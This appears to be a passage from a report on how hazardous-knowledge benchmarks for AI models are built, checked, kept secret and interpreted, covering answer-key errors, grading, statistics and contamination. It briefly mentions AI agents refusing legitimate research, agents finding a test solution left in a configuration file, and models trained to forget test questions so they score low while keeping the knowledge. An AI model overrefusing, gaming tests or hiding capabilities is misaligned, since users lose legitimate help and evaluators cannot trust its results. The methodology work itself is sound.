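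Governments may know more about chemical risks than these publications suggest. In 2024, AISI said it was working with government experts to directly test the capabilities most relevant to national security. It also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. The gap between chemistry and biology is therefore a gap in the public evidence, and the classified evidence may look different.

### What ordinary chemistry adds

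ChemBench, a general chemistry benchmark published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, compares models with human chemists on questions unrelated to weapons. According to Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, which covered an earlier version of the study, models outscored the chemists in every topic area but could not reliably apply chemical reasoning or accurately judge their own performance.

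This helps in interpreting WMDP-Chem scores, since Reflection AI reports no human score for comparison. If models beat chemists at ordinary chemistry, a high WMDP-Chem score is not surprising and may reflect general ability more than special knowledge of weapons. A tester could check by running many models on both benchmarks and looking more closely at any that did much better on WMDP-Chem than their general chemistry scores would predict.

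The ChemBench study also raises the issue of confidence, which most hazardous-knowledge scores do not measure. The University of Jena's *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry* reports that the human experts hesitated more than the models and questioned their own conclusions. Kevin Jablonka, who worked on the study, warns that a model which gives wrong answers "with high conviction" can cause problems in sensitive areas of research.

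A model's overconfidence matters most to novices, who are least able to notice it. If a model confidently tells the student that her aspirin is pure, an experienced chemist would see the low melting point and disagree, but the student may throw away a good method or keep a bad product. Overconfidence would also make a model a less reliable guide for a novice with harmful aims, even if its total score were high.

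Likelihood scoring produces some of the numbers needed to study whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 90% on 100 questions, about 90 of those answers should be right. If only 70 are right, the model is overconfident. Developers who run WMDP-Chem this way could publish that comparison alongside the total score with almost no extra work, although the probability of a letter may not match how certain the model sounds in conversation.

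## Who writes the questions, and how are the answers checked?

Any measure of a model's accuracy or confidence depends on the answer key. If the key is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong, and high confidence in that answer looks like overconfidence. Question writers therefore put each question through several checks before accepting it. Each check removes some errors but also affects which questions end up in the set.

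Developers usually describe these checks in a sentence or two. Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, two companies that built a set of prompts about bacterial weapons, give a much fuller account. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, divided an attack into tasks and collected questions that an attacker might ask about each one. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team arrived at the finished set of 1,010 prompts, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) used a smaller set to test whether AI agents recognise a hazard hidden in a research request and how often they turn down legitimate research.

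Two general exams are useful as harmless comparisons. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues) describes an OpenAI exam in physics, chemistry and biology. Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects and bans questions related to weapons of mass destruction. It comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also made WMDP together, and at least three of the organisers listed in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) co-wrote WMDP.

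| Set | Writers | Size before and after selection | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | 7 specialists and 8 non-specialists for the first questions | Over 7,000 candidate prompts; 1,010 kept | Removal of duplicates, comparison with web search, quality control |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | 14 specialists | 107 tasks in the final set | Internal peer review |
| FrontierScience | 42 olympiad medallists and coaches; 45 scientists | Over 700 questions; 160 published, the rest held back | Filter against OpenAI's models, one or two independent reviews, final expert review |
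| Humanity's Last Exam | Nearly 1,000 contributors | Over 70,000 attempts; 2,500 public questions | Filter against several models, two rounds of review |

### Finding writers and giving them a threat model

Recruiting specialists prevents the most basic mistakes, but the questions then reflect whichever specialists agreed to take part. The topics of FrontierScience's research questions depend on its contributors' fields. Wang and colleagues explain that its olympiad-style questions lean towards physics and chemistry because it is easier in those subjects to write questions whose answer is a number or a formula. Biology has fewer questions because its answers are harder to check. Each writer has more influence in a small team. The 14 specialists behind BioSecBench-Refusal wrote about eight tasks each, so one person's blind spot can affect all the tasks they wrote.

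Payment also affects what people write. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) offered co-authorship and $500,000 in prizes, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Because a question first had to stump several leading models, contributors had a reason to look for anything that would make a model fail. A question with a wrong answer key is likely to pass that test, since a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

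Another weakness of specialists as question writers is that they no longer ask what beginners ask. Ackerman and colleagues therefore recruited eight people, mostly at graduate-student level, with little or no technical background in biology, alongside seven experts. At least three people, including at least one expert, wrote questions for each task. Tasks where AI seemed likely to help most went to five people.

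The writers also need a threat model, so that they know whose questions to imagine. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard includes sample wording for one, which describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier. A writer with that group in mind would ask about technique at a beginner's level, while one imagining a state laboratory would ask about the field's most advanced research.

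Ackerman and colleagues built their threat model with ten biosecurity experts, whose past and present employers include the FBI and Johns Hopkins University. The experts revised a draft that divides an attack into nine categories and 27 elements, then listed 117 tasks and marked which ones were essential to an attacker. This process catches questions that are sound but have little to do with weapons. The WMDP team removed 247 biology questions for that reason.

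The structure also makes a total score easier to interpret. Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that take a test of 100 questions, split into ten groups of ten that each measure a different aspect of risk. The first model answers four questions correctly in every group, while the second answers every question correctly in five groups and none in the rest. The second model scores 50 and the first scores 40, but a tester can't tell which is more dangerous without knowing which groups the second model got right. They also point out that a model could get three-quarters of the questions wrong and still be dangerous, if its correct answers together give fairly complete instructions for one task.

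A threat model is limited by what its writers can imagine. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who builds these benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the writers have to reason from past cases. Liu and colleagues also recommend starting from historical attempts, while allowing for what new technology might make possible. Questions written this way will cover familiar routes well but may miss a new one.

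### A second expert looks at the key

Suppose a writer drafts a harmless question about a buffer, a solution that holds acidity steady. A student sets her buffer to pH 8.0 at room temperature and leaves it in a cold room. The next day, her meter reads 8.6. What happened? The writer's answer is that the student used Tris, a common laboratory buffer that becomes more alkaline as it cools.

A second expert who answers without seeing the key might say that the student forgot to recalibrate her meter in the cold. That is a reasonable answer, because the draft never named the buffer or mentioned calibration. The writer knew both facts and didn't notice they were missing. In the revised item, the buffer is Tris and the student calibrated the meter at 4 °C.

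Blind answering catches most wrong answer keys, but it also discards good questions. Suppose that ten of 100 draft questions have wrong keys and that the second expert finds the true answer 70% of the time. She will agree with the key on 63 of the 90 sound questions. She will usually disagree with the ten wrong keys, though she might repeat the writer's mistake on one. If the team keeps only the 64 questions where the two experts agree, the share of wrong keys falls from 10% to under 2%, but the team loses 27 sound questions, probably the hardest ones.

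The most specialised question sets would lose too many questions under a rule that kept only those a second expert could answer in half an hour. Virologists averaged about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test within their own specialities, so little of that test would remain. Writers and reviewers of such questions have to settle many of the answers by discussion.

In FrontierScience, reviewers saw the question, answer and worked solution together. This is quicker, and a reviewer can catch slips in the reasoning, but someone who has just read a persuasive solution is less likely to think of a problem it overlooks, such as an uncalibrated meter. If the writer and reviewer disagreed, they had to reach a consensus or drop the question. This rule removes many disputed answers, but it can favour the more stubborn expert. FrontierScience required at least one independent review for an olympiad-style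 question and two for a research question. Experts then looked over the whole set.

Wintermute and colleagues say they reviewed tasks internally for technical accuracy and fit with the benchmark. People working on the same project know its aims, so they can judge whether a task fits, but they are also likely to share its assumptions. The two-expert check for WMDP used people from different organisations, which reduces that risk.

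### Could a search engine answer it?

The revised buffer question is clearly worded and has a correct key, but a web search answers it in seconds, so it measures little of what a model adds to the tools people already have. Ackerman and colleagues removed such questions early. Removing these and the unclear, duplicate and off-topic questions cut their original 2,991 questions to 1,361.

They applied a stricter version of the test to the candidate prompts, which came from a web-based writing exercise, red-teaming and existing benchmarks. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, list four reasons for keeping a prompt:

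- The information may not be on the web.
- A simple search is not enough, because the answer requires further analysis.
- The information is probably there, but finding it all could take hours.
- Searching gave a wrong answer.

These reasons differ a good deal, since a model that supplies unpublished knowledge does something more remarkable than one that saves someone an afternoon of reading. The result also depends on who searches and when, since a librarian finds more than a hurried student.

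When the team tested one openly available model, experts rated between 87% and 90% of its answers as at least mostly accurate, regardless of why the prompt was in the set. That is surprising for the prompts whose answers may not be on the web. The information may have been online after all, or the model may have worked it out. Experts may also have given high marks to answers that sounded plausible but that they couldn't easily check.

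Ackerman and colleagues interpret good answers to these prompts as a sign of uplift, because the prompts would have been difficult for a search engine. They use "uplift" to mean that a model outperforms another information tool. Nobody in the trial attempted a task both with and without the model, so the results do not measure how much it increases what a person can do.

### Questions that stump the models

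Both general exams also excluded questions that current models could answer. The buffer question would fail this check too. If a model answered an olympiad-style question correctly, Wang and colleagues considered the question invalid until its writer changed it. They discarded or heavily revised research questions on which OpenAI's internal models scored well. They acknowledge that this probably biases the exam against OpenAI's models, because they did not remove the questions that other companies' models answered best.

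The more serious problem is that the filter selects for questions with wrong answer keys. If the writer of the buffer item had mistakenly put down "the meter needs recalibrating" as the answer, every good model would give temperature as the cause and be marked wrong. The item would then look difficult and pass the filter.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Writers submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys. A model answers 80% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so 190 of them remain after filtering. It matches the wrong key on 10% of the 50 faulty questions, so 45 of those remain. The share of questions with wrong keys has risen from 5% to 19% (45 out of 235). The filter raises this share further as models improve. If the model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, only 95 of them remain and the share reaches 32%.

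Careful review after the filter can fix much of this. If reviewers caught and removed two-thirds of the 45 faulty questions, 15 of the remaining 205 would be faulty, or about 7%. Testers could also look for questions where several unrelated models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Those keys are the most worth rechecking, although the models will sometimes share an error.

Humanity's Last Exam used both the filter and a review. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly. Those questions went to reviewers with graduate degrees. About 6,000 became candidates, and 2,500 are in the public set. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer.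 Checking was therefore weakest after the filter, where wrong answer keys were most concentrated.

### What an audit found

In July 2025, FutureHouse, the organisation behind ProtocolQA, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, says the audit covered all 321 text-only questions in these subjects. FutureHouse checked the answers using independent experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on how one interpreted the question.

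The exam's makers agreed that it contained errors but disputed how many. Scale AI ran its own check, revised the exam's preprint in September 2025, and put the error rate at 18%. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

The higher figure warrants some caution. FutureHouse builds AI tools for searching the literature, so the audit also advertised its product. An answer in the key can also contradict published papers and still be right, because the exam accepted questions based on unpublished research. Scale AI, however, was checking its own exam and had an interest in a low figure. Even if the lower figure of 18% is right, nearly one in five answers were wrong, although specialists wrote the questions and other specialists reviewed them.

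Wrong answer keys limit the highest possible score. If 18% of the keys are wrong, as Scale AI estimates, a solver who knows every answer would score 82%. If 29% are wrong, the figure The Decoder reports, the same solver would score 71%. The questions that depend on interpretation could lower the score further. If the solver's answers matched the key on only half of those, the score would be about 60%.

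For an imperfect solver, the formula needs a second term:

observed score = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*ew*

Here *p* is the share of questions the solver truly answers correctly, and *w* is the chance that a wrong answer matches a wrong key. If *e* is 18% and *w* is close to zero, a solver who answers 60% of questions correctly scores about 49%, and one who answers 80% correctly scores about 66%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

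The effect of wrong answer keys on comparisons between models and people is harder to predict. Typing errors in the key would lower experts' and models' scores in much the same way. But if the key reflects a common misconception, experts who share it would gain marks that a better-informed model loses, and the model's lead over the experts would look smaller than it is.

Errors in the answer key also affect measurements of confidence. On the exam, models often gave answers that were marked wrong with high confidence, but some of those answers, at least in chemistry and biology, were presumably correct. The models may still be overconfident, but by less than reported.

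The audit's error rate can't be applied to hazardous-knowledge sets, because Humanity's Last Exam combined large prizes, a strict filter and a quick review. A set that doesn't filter out questions models answer correctly should have fewer wrong answers in its key. The audit is still a warning to developers who replace a saturated test with questions chosen because the latest model fails them.

### Marking without a key

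In the trial of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which has no answer keys, 15 experts judged the model's long written answers directly. Some had PhD-level backgrounds in microbiology or related fields, and others knew about biodefence or covert operations. They rated each answer for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public, and estimated how likely a user would be to accept it.

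Ackerman and colleagues report that 88% of the answers scored at least 6 out of 10 for accuracy, meaning mostly accurate, but only 42% scored at least 6 for completeness. The experts thought that more than half of the answers probably lacked the detail needed to carry out the task. Marking the answers only as right or wrong would have hidden this gap and made the model look close to expert.

The drawback is that every new model needs a new round of expert marking. Each expert rated about 200 to 400 of the 942 answers, which works out to roughly three to six ratings per answer. If different experts mark the next model, a difference between the two models' scores could come from the markers.

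Experts also disagree, and the team's way of handling this can discard useful ratings. It took the median rating for each answer, discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from it, and calculated a new median. Suppose three experts rate an answer's accuracy at 2, 8 and 9 out of 10. The median is 8, so the team drops the 2 and the new median is 8.5. But the expert who gave the 2 may have been the only one to notice a serious mistake. If four experts gave 1, 2, 8 and 9, the median would be 5 and the team would discard all four ratings. Ackerman and colleagues say that discarding ratings changed their medians by less than 2%, so it probably mattered little in this trial, but the disagreements would still be worth publishing.

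Their results contain at least one error. Under the looser of two rules for combining the ratings, 47.6% of all answers passed the lower threshold for concern, but the shares for the nine categories run from 76% to 94%. An overall share can't be lower than the share in every category. The category figures may come from a different version of the rule. The separate ratings for accuracy and completeness are safer to use, because their totals are consistent with their category figures.

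### Rubrics and model markers

A rubric is a compromise between a fixed answer key and a grader's free judgement. Each question in FrontierScience's research section has a rubric that lists conditions worth 10 points in total, and an answer succeeds if it earns at least seven. For the buffer question, a rubric might give four points for citing the effect of temperature on Tris, two for ruling out the meter, and four for advising the student to set the pH at the temperature at which she will use the buffer.

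An answer that explains everything but omits the advice would get six points and fail. If it included half of the advice and the rubric allowed one point for that, it would pass. Small differences in how points are assigned can therefore change a pass rate, especially when many answers score near the threshold. Wang and colleagues expect rubric marking to be less precise than checking a number, so they reviewed the research questions more heavily.

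Expert markers are expensive, so testers more often use another model to mark answers. This expense led Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) to work on automated marking at RAND. Their paper, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, applies it to biology questions and to instructions for common laboratory techniques. OpenAI does use experts for some tests. Its *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026) describes LifeSciBench as a benchmark judged by outside experts across six areas of life-science work.

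Some question sets are harder to mark than others. For Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's o3-mini only checked whether a short answer matched the key, for instance whether 0.5 was the same as one half. For FrontierScience, GPT-5 had to assess whether a long argument met each condition in a rubric. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and it tied for first place on the research section. It may have given higher marks to answers like its own, although Wang and colleagues report no meaningful difference between model and human markers.

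BioSecBench-Refusal avoids the problem in one of its two formats by scoring answers with fixed rules. The agent accepts or refuses a request and chooses its reasons from a set list, and a program compares these choices with a human reviewer's. This scoring is consistent, but it can make passing too easy. A correct refusal passes if at least one reason matches, so an agent that listed every reason would pass whenever it was right to refuse.

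UK AISI checked its automated grader with Cohen's kappa, which is more informative than the percentage of agreement because it accounts for agreement by chance. Suppose two markers agree on 90 of 100 answers. If each accepts half of the answers, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.8. If the test is so hard that each accepts only ten, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa is 0.44. In the second case, the markers agree mostly on which answers to reject, and only five of the ten answers that each thinks deserve credit are the same.

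Kappa does not show whether a marker more often rejects correct answers or accepts incorrect ones. Suppose an AI model marking answers rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of incorrect ones. A model with a true score of 40% would then score 39%, with 36 points from correct answers and three from incorrect ones. But a model with a true score of 10% would score 13.5%, and one with a true score of 80% would score 73%. These errors make the gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is, so developers should publish both error rates as well as a measure of agreement.

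### How much is luck?

Even with perfect keys and markers, a score depends on which questions the writers happened to include. For a score *p* on *n* unrelated questions, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 44% on the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test has a margin of error of plus or minus 5.4 points. A score of 40% on the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench has a margin of 7.7 points. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, and the exam's makers give a margin of 1.7 points, which matches the same formula for its 2,500 questions. These margins account only for chance, so a larger exam has a smaller margin even though it has the same share of wrong answers in its key if its writers make mistakes at the same rate.

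The margin for TroubleshootingBench is too small, though, because its questions come in groups of three about the same protocol. To correct it, a tester multiplies the margin by

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. If *r* is 0.3, a plausible value rather than a measured one, the margin grows from 7.7 points to 9.7. The 156 questions are then worth about 98 unrelated ones.

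Correlated questions can be a bigger problem in large sets. Ackerman and colleagues warn that 10 or 20 prompts may all depend on the same underlying ability, so that one improvement in a model looks like many. If the questions came in groups of 10 with the same correlation, 1,000 of them would provide only about as much information as 270 independent questions.

Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the luck, because both face the same easy and hard ones. Suppose one model gets 74 of 156 questions right and another gets 62, a difference of 7.7 points. If the models had taken separate tests, the margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points. On a shared test, the comparison depends only on the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If there were 25 that only the first model got right and 13 that only the second did, the margin would fall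 to about 7.6 points, which the lead just exceeds. Grouped questions would widen the margin again. Testers can do this calculation only if they keep each model's result on every question.

Many announced improvements are smaller than this. On MedChemBench, a harmless test of medicinal chemistry, OpenAI reports 27.5% for GPT-Rosalind and 25.1% for GPT-5.5. If the two models had taken separate tests, each test would have needed about 2,600 questions for a 2.4-point lead to exceed the margin. A shared test would need fewer, and how many fewer depends on how often the models' results differed.

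## Who may see the questions, and what does secrecy cost?

FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because the questions are public. Outsiders could not audit most of the harder biology and chemistry sets in the same way, because their owners decide who may read them. Access ranges from free download to use within a single organisation.

| Access | Example | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
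| Public | WMDP's multiple-choice questions | Read every item, check the key and run the test |
| Public with a withheld part | FrontierScience, with 160 published questions and the rest held back | Check the published part and take the rest on trust |
| Shared on request | BioTIER; Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Ask the owner for access |
| Held by one company or government | OpenAI's Gryphon set; UK AISI's Chemistry QA | Read a description and any scores the owner publishes |

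Some owners share their question sets on request and decide who can be trusted with them. Marshall and colleagues offer BioTIER's data to organisations with a track record in AI safety research. The VCT is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

One project can also use several levels of access. Anyone can download WMDP's published questions, but researchers who want the biology papers for its unlearning experiments must fill in a request form from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. They must name their institutions and collaborators and agree not to pass the papers on. The project's 122 most sensitive questions stayed private.

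### Hazard and contamination

Owners withhold questions for two reasons, which call for different precautions. One is information hazard, the risk that true information will help someone do harm. A set can be hazardous even if no single question is. Suppose a brewery with a secret yeast published a 100-question exam, and 30 of the questions were about the temperature of the culture on its second day. A rival who couldn't answer any of them would still learn to study the temperature on that day.

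Test results can be hazardous in the same way. On one theme in BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt they should have refused. Even among the four models that refused most reliably, that theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the wrongly answered prompts. The researchers identified the theme only by a code because naming it would help attackers choose what to ask about.

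The other reason for secrecy is contamination. A model that can work out half of the answers and has also memorised a fifth of the questions will score about 60% instead of 50%. An owner can reduce this risk by publishing the questions without the answer key, but that doesn't reduce any hazard from revealing topics that would help an attacker. That hazard also remains after the owner stops using the set, when contamination no longer matters.

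Owners don't always explain which reason applies. OpenAI, for example, calls the Gryphon set uncontaminated but doesn't say whether publishing it would be dangerous.

Contamination usually makes a model's score overstate its knowledge, which is the safer error for a test meant to rule out hazardous knowledge. But if a developer trains a model to refuse or forget the exact test questions, the model could score low while retaining almost all the related knowledge. This is a reason to keep some tests from developers as well as from the public.

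### Catching a leak

A canary string is a long random code that an owner puts in every copy of a question set. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. Testers can also check whether a finished model has seen it. The blog post *The benchmark leak* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes comparing the probability a model assigns to the real string with the probabilities it assigns to random strings of the same length. If the real string is much more probable, the model has probably seen it.

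The post acknowledges that anyone can remove the string deliberately, but argues that most contamination is accidental. The string can fail even when contamination is accidental, because a student who copies one question into a web forum is unlikely to copy the string with it. Checking for the string also requires the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. That guarantee doesn't extend to later models, so the owner has to keep paying for new questions. At WMDP's average of $48 each, 300 new questions would cost about $14,400, and specialist laboratory questions presumably cost more.

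A model can also find answers during the test, by searching the web or opening a file that contains them. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination and notes that it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model. In one of NIST's own cybersecurity tests, AI agents found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

A third check compares models' scores on old questions with their scores on new or withheld ones. SecureBio withholds part of its evaluations, shares the rest, and regularly compares scores on the two parts. A model that does much better on the shared part may have trained on it.

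A small gap between a model's scores on shared and withheld questions is hard to interpret. If a model scores 55% on 250 shared questions and 45% on 70 withheld ones, the gap is ten points, but chance alone could produce a gap of about 13. The withheld questions may also be harder. A tester can check this by running older models whose training ended before anyone wrote the questions. If they show the same gap, the cause is difficulty, not a leak.

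The comparison also misses anything that raises both scores. If a developer hired virologists to write practice questions in the same style, its model would improve on both the shared and withheld parts. The comparison would not show whether the model had learned virology or only become practiced with the format.

### Whose computers see the questions?

To use a private question, a tester has to put it to a model on somebody's computer. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the usual choice. Either the developer sends its model to the evaluator and risks losing control of it, or the evaluator sends the questions to the developer and risks revealing the test. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside testing, argues that current methods protect the evaluator's privacy especially poorly.

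To limit the damage, SecureBio does not give developers the answers or marking information for its private sets, and it forbids them to train on any part of its evaluations. It reports only overall scores so that developers can't work on particular questions. These rules should make cheating harder, but a developer with the questions could pay virologists to write its own answer key. SecureBio's published principles also set no deadline for developers to delete the questions from their records.

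The held-back questions may not be entirely safe either. SecureBio says it does not share them with any outside organisation, but it regularly tests models on them. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the questions must be sent there, and the developer could keep a copy unless it has agreed not to.

Secure enclaves can let evaluators test a company's model without revealing their questions to the company. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, reports two pilots with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested the model with unreleased prompts. They could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service,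 so the evaluators had to trust the technology, rather than Google, to keep their prompts secret.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial with UK AISI and Anthropic that used a public biology dataset and an openly available model as stand-ins. The newer pilots are an advance because both sides had something to lose, but Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models, and a developer has more to lose with its best one. Hiding the responses also means that a developer that doubts its score can't read them to find out what went wrong. NIST's *Announcement* of a research agreement with OpenMined suggests that the US government wants to develop such methods further.

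Owners also have to decide when to retire a question. A leaked question should go at once, but it is harder to decide what to do with one that every model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right and the owner drops 20 that all models can answer. The model now scores 40 out of 80, or 50%, although it hasn't changed. To track progress, the owner has to rescore older models on the remaining questions. That is easy if the owner kept each model's result on every question, but without those results, a model that its developer has withdrawn may be impossible to rescore. SecureBio checks for leaked tasks, but its principles include no rule on when to retire a task.

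### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders found many of the known faults in public question sets, including WMDP's harmless biology questions and the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam. A private set may have just as many faults, but few people can notice them. Outsiders also can't repeat a private test. OpenAI has published conflicting TroubleshootingBench scores for GPT-5.5, and nobody else can run the 156 questions to see which is right.

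In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight developers and found many described in too little detail to interpret. They counted a model release as covered if it came with even a line or two about methods and results. As far as they knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not disclosed whether they ran such evaluations. At least xAI has since done so, in a model card for Grok 4.6 that lists virology tests.

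Anthropic gave the most detail, but even its reports had basic gaps. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, it described a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its level of concern at five times that score, or 125%. That is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and the card didn't give the range. Ho and Berg found no clear thresholds for individual evaluations in the reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

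Ho and Berg accept that developers leave out some details to avoid helping attackers, but consider this "unlikely to be the full story". Developers also omitted score ranges, how hard testers had tried to draw out a model's abilities, and who had done the red-teaming. A score range seems unlikely to help an attacker. Without these details, readers have to take the results on trust, and Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to test too little or under-report because a worrying result creates extra safety work.

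Secrecy also makes it hard to compare companies' models. Ho and Berg found that, apart from saturated public benchmarks, it is rare to know how one company's model performs on another's test. Outside testers supplied some of the missing comparisons, but they published less often and sometimes withheld the models' names.

### Why secrecy can be worth it

Nobody can withdraw a question set once it has spread across the internet, so an owner who isn't sure whether a set would help an attacker has good reason to wait before publishing it. A developer that has disclosed too little can still disclose more later.

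Private questions can also measure danger better than public ones, because their owner can ask about the problems that matter most. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, concentrates on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. If SecureBio had to publish every question, it would probably have to choose safer subjects that reveal less about the risk.

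A private set should also stay useful for longer. The VCT has outlasted WMDP, for example. Secrecy may not explain much of that, since the VCT is also newer and harder, but models would surely have caught up faster if its questions and answers had been online.

Ho and Berg point out that the right amount of disclosure depends on whom an evaluation is for. A developer can brief a government official on details that it should not publish. This is a reason to limit access to the questions, the answer keys, the list of topics and any blind spots in a model's refusals, but not to withhold the number of questions, the marking rule, the range of scores or the conditions under which experts took the test. The brewery could announce that its exam has 100 questions, that its own brewers average 70 and that a model scored 35 without telling its rivals anything about yeast.

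### Compromises

OpenAI's description of TroubleshootingBench shows how much the owner of a question set can safely publish. The description is detailed enough for a reader to find weaknesses, such as the grouping of questions in threes. Sample questions help too, although the owner chooses them and can't use them in later tests.

An independent expert could provide a stronger check by examining a random sample of questions and answers in confidence. If she found no wrong answers among 50, the error rate for the whole set would probably be below 6%. If 18% of the answers were wrong, as Scale AI estimated for Humanity's Last Exam, she would almost certainly find at least one. At half an hour per question, the review would take 25 hours. The owner could then publish her findings without revealing any questions.

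Independent testers can compare different companies' models by putting the same questions to all of them. SecureBio's report on the pre-release GPT-5.5 gives expert comparisons, margins of error and refusal rates, and notes that the biological content filter was off during the tests. Under SecureBio's principles, developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable results, and no funding may depend on the findings.

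The principles also include a test for information hazards. SecureBio withholds material that falls within BioTIER's list of requests to refuse, or that it judges hazardous after consulting academics, civil society or governments. It also discloses whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. This arrangement is better than leaving the decision to a developer, which has a commercial interest in the result.

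SecureBio still writes most of the questions it runs, so its assessments are independent of the developer but give outsiders no way to check the answer keys. Developers can also refuse testers access to their models. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, argues for having third-party auditors do the measurement, as other high-stakes industries do. This would work only if developers could not refuse. Governments could also hold the tests. NIST has started a programme that hides its test data from developers, but it will begin with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

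### What NIST and the EU ask for

Official guidance in 2026 is mostly about sound methods and gives developers little direction on how much to publish. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, with comments open until 31 March. The draft sets out voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results.

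In July, testing bodies from ten governments built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They advise evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, and to record any changes to the procedure and how these affected the results. They also say that any human baseline used for comparison with a model should be statistically robust, and that evaluators should check automatic marking against human judgement on a representative sample. They accept keeping questions or answers private as a way to limit contamination. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't explain what a high score means for the risk of an attack.

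A separate NIST publication, *New Report*, warns that benchmark reports may rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different kinds of performance or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. For example, SecureBio's margin of 0.3 points for GPT-5.5 on the VCT is easy to misread because it presumably reflects only repeated runs on the same questions.

NIST is also drafting templates for public documents about models and datasets that list the details developers should or could include. Comments closed on 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), and NIST plans to pass the final draft to a standards organisation. NIST expects the text will probably change again there.

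The EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. According to the international network, which cites an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter, developers must show that their evaluations are reproducible and have both internal and external validity. For a question set, internal validity would mean that a score reflects what the model knows, not a leaked answer key or a habit of picking the longest option. External validity means that results hold under real-world conditions, which is hard to show when nobody can safely run the real task.

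A test is reproducible if someone who repeats it gets the same result. A developer could demonstrate this without publishing its questions, for instance by letting an approved tester run them again. Demonstrating it would be much harder if the developer let nobody else use the questions.

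## Do higher scores mean that a novice gets further in the laboratory?

Only one large trial has tested whether models that score well on biology question sets help novices get further in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025, novices worked on harmless laboratory tasks for eight weeks, and about half of the novices used the best models then available. One of those models had already outscored nearly all the virologists who took the VCT, yet the novices who used the models finished the main tasks no more often than those who had only the internet. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. Later work on its records suggests that both wrong answers from the models and inexperience held the novices back.

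### Six links between a score and a result

Suppose a beginner wants to grow a pure culture of brewer's yeast, but bacteria get into her broth and turn it sour. A model can help her only if all six links in this table hold.

| Link | In the yeast example | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | A sour smell suggests bacteria | Question sets |
| The model gives the answer | It doesn't refuse | Refusal tests, or question sets run with safeguards on |
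| The novice asks the right question | She mentions the smell | Trials with people |
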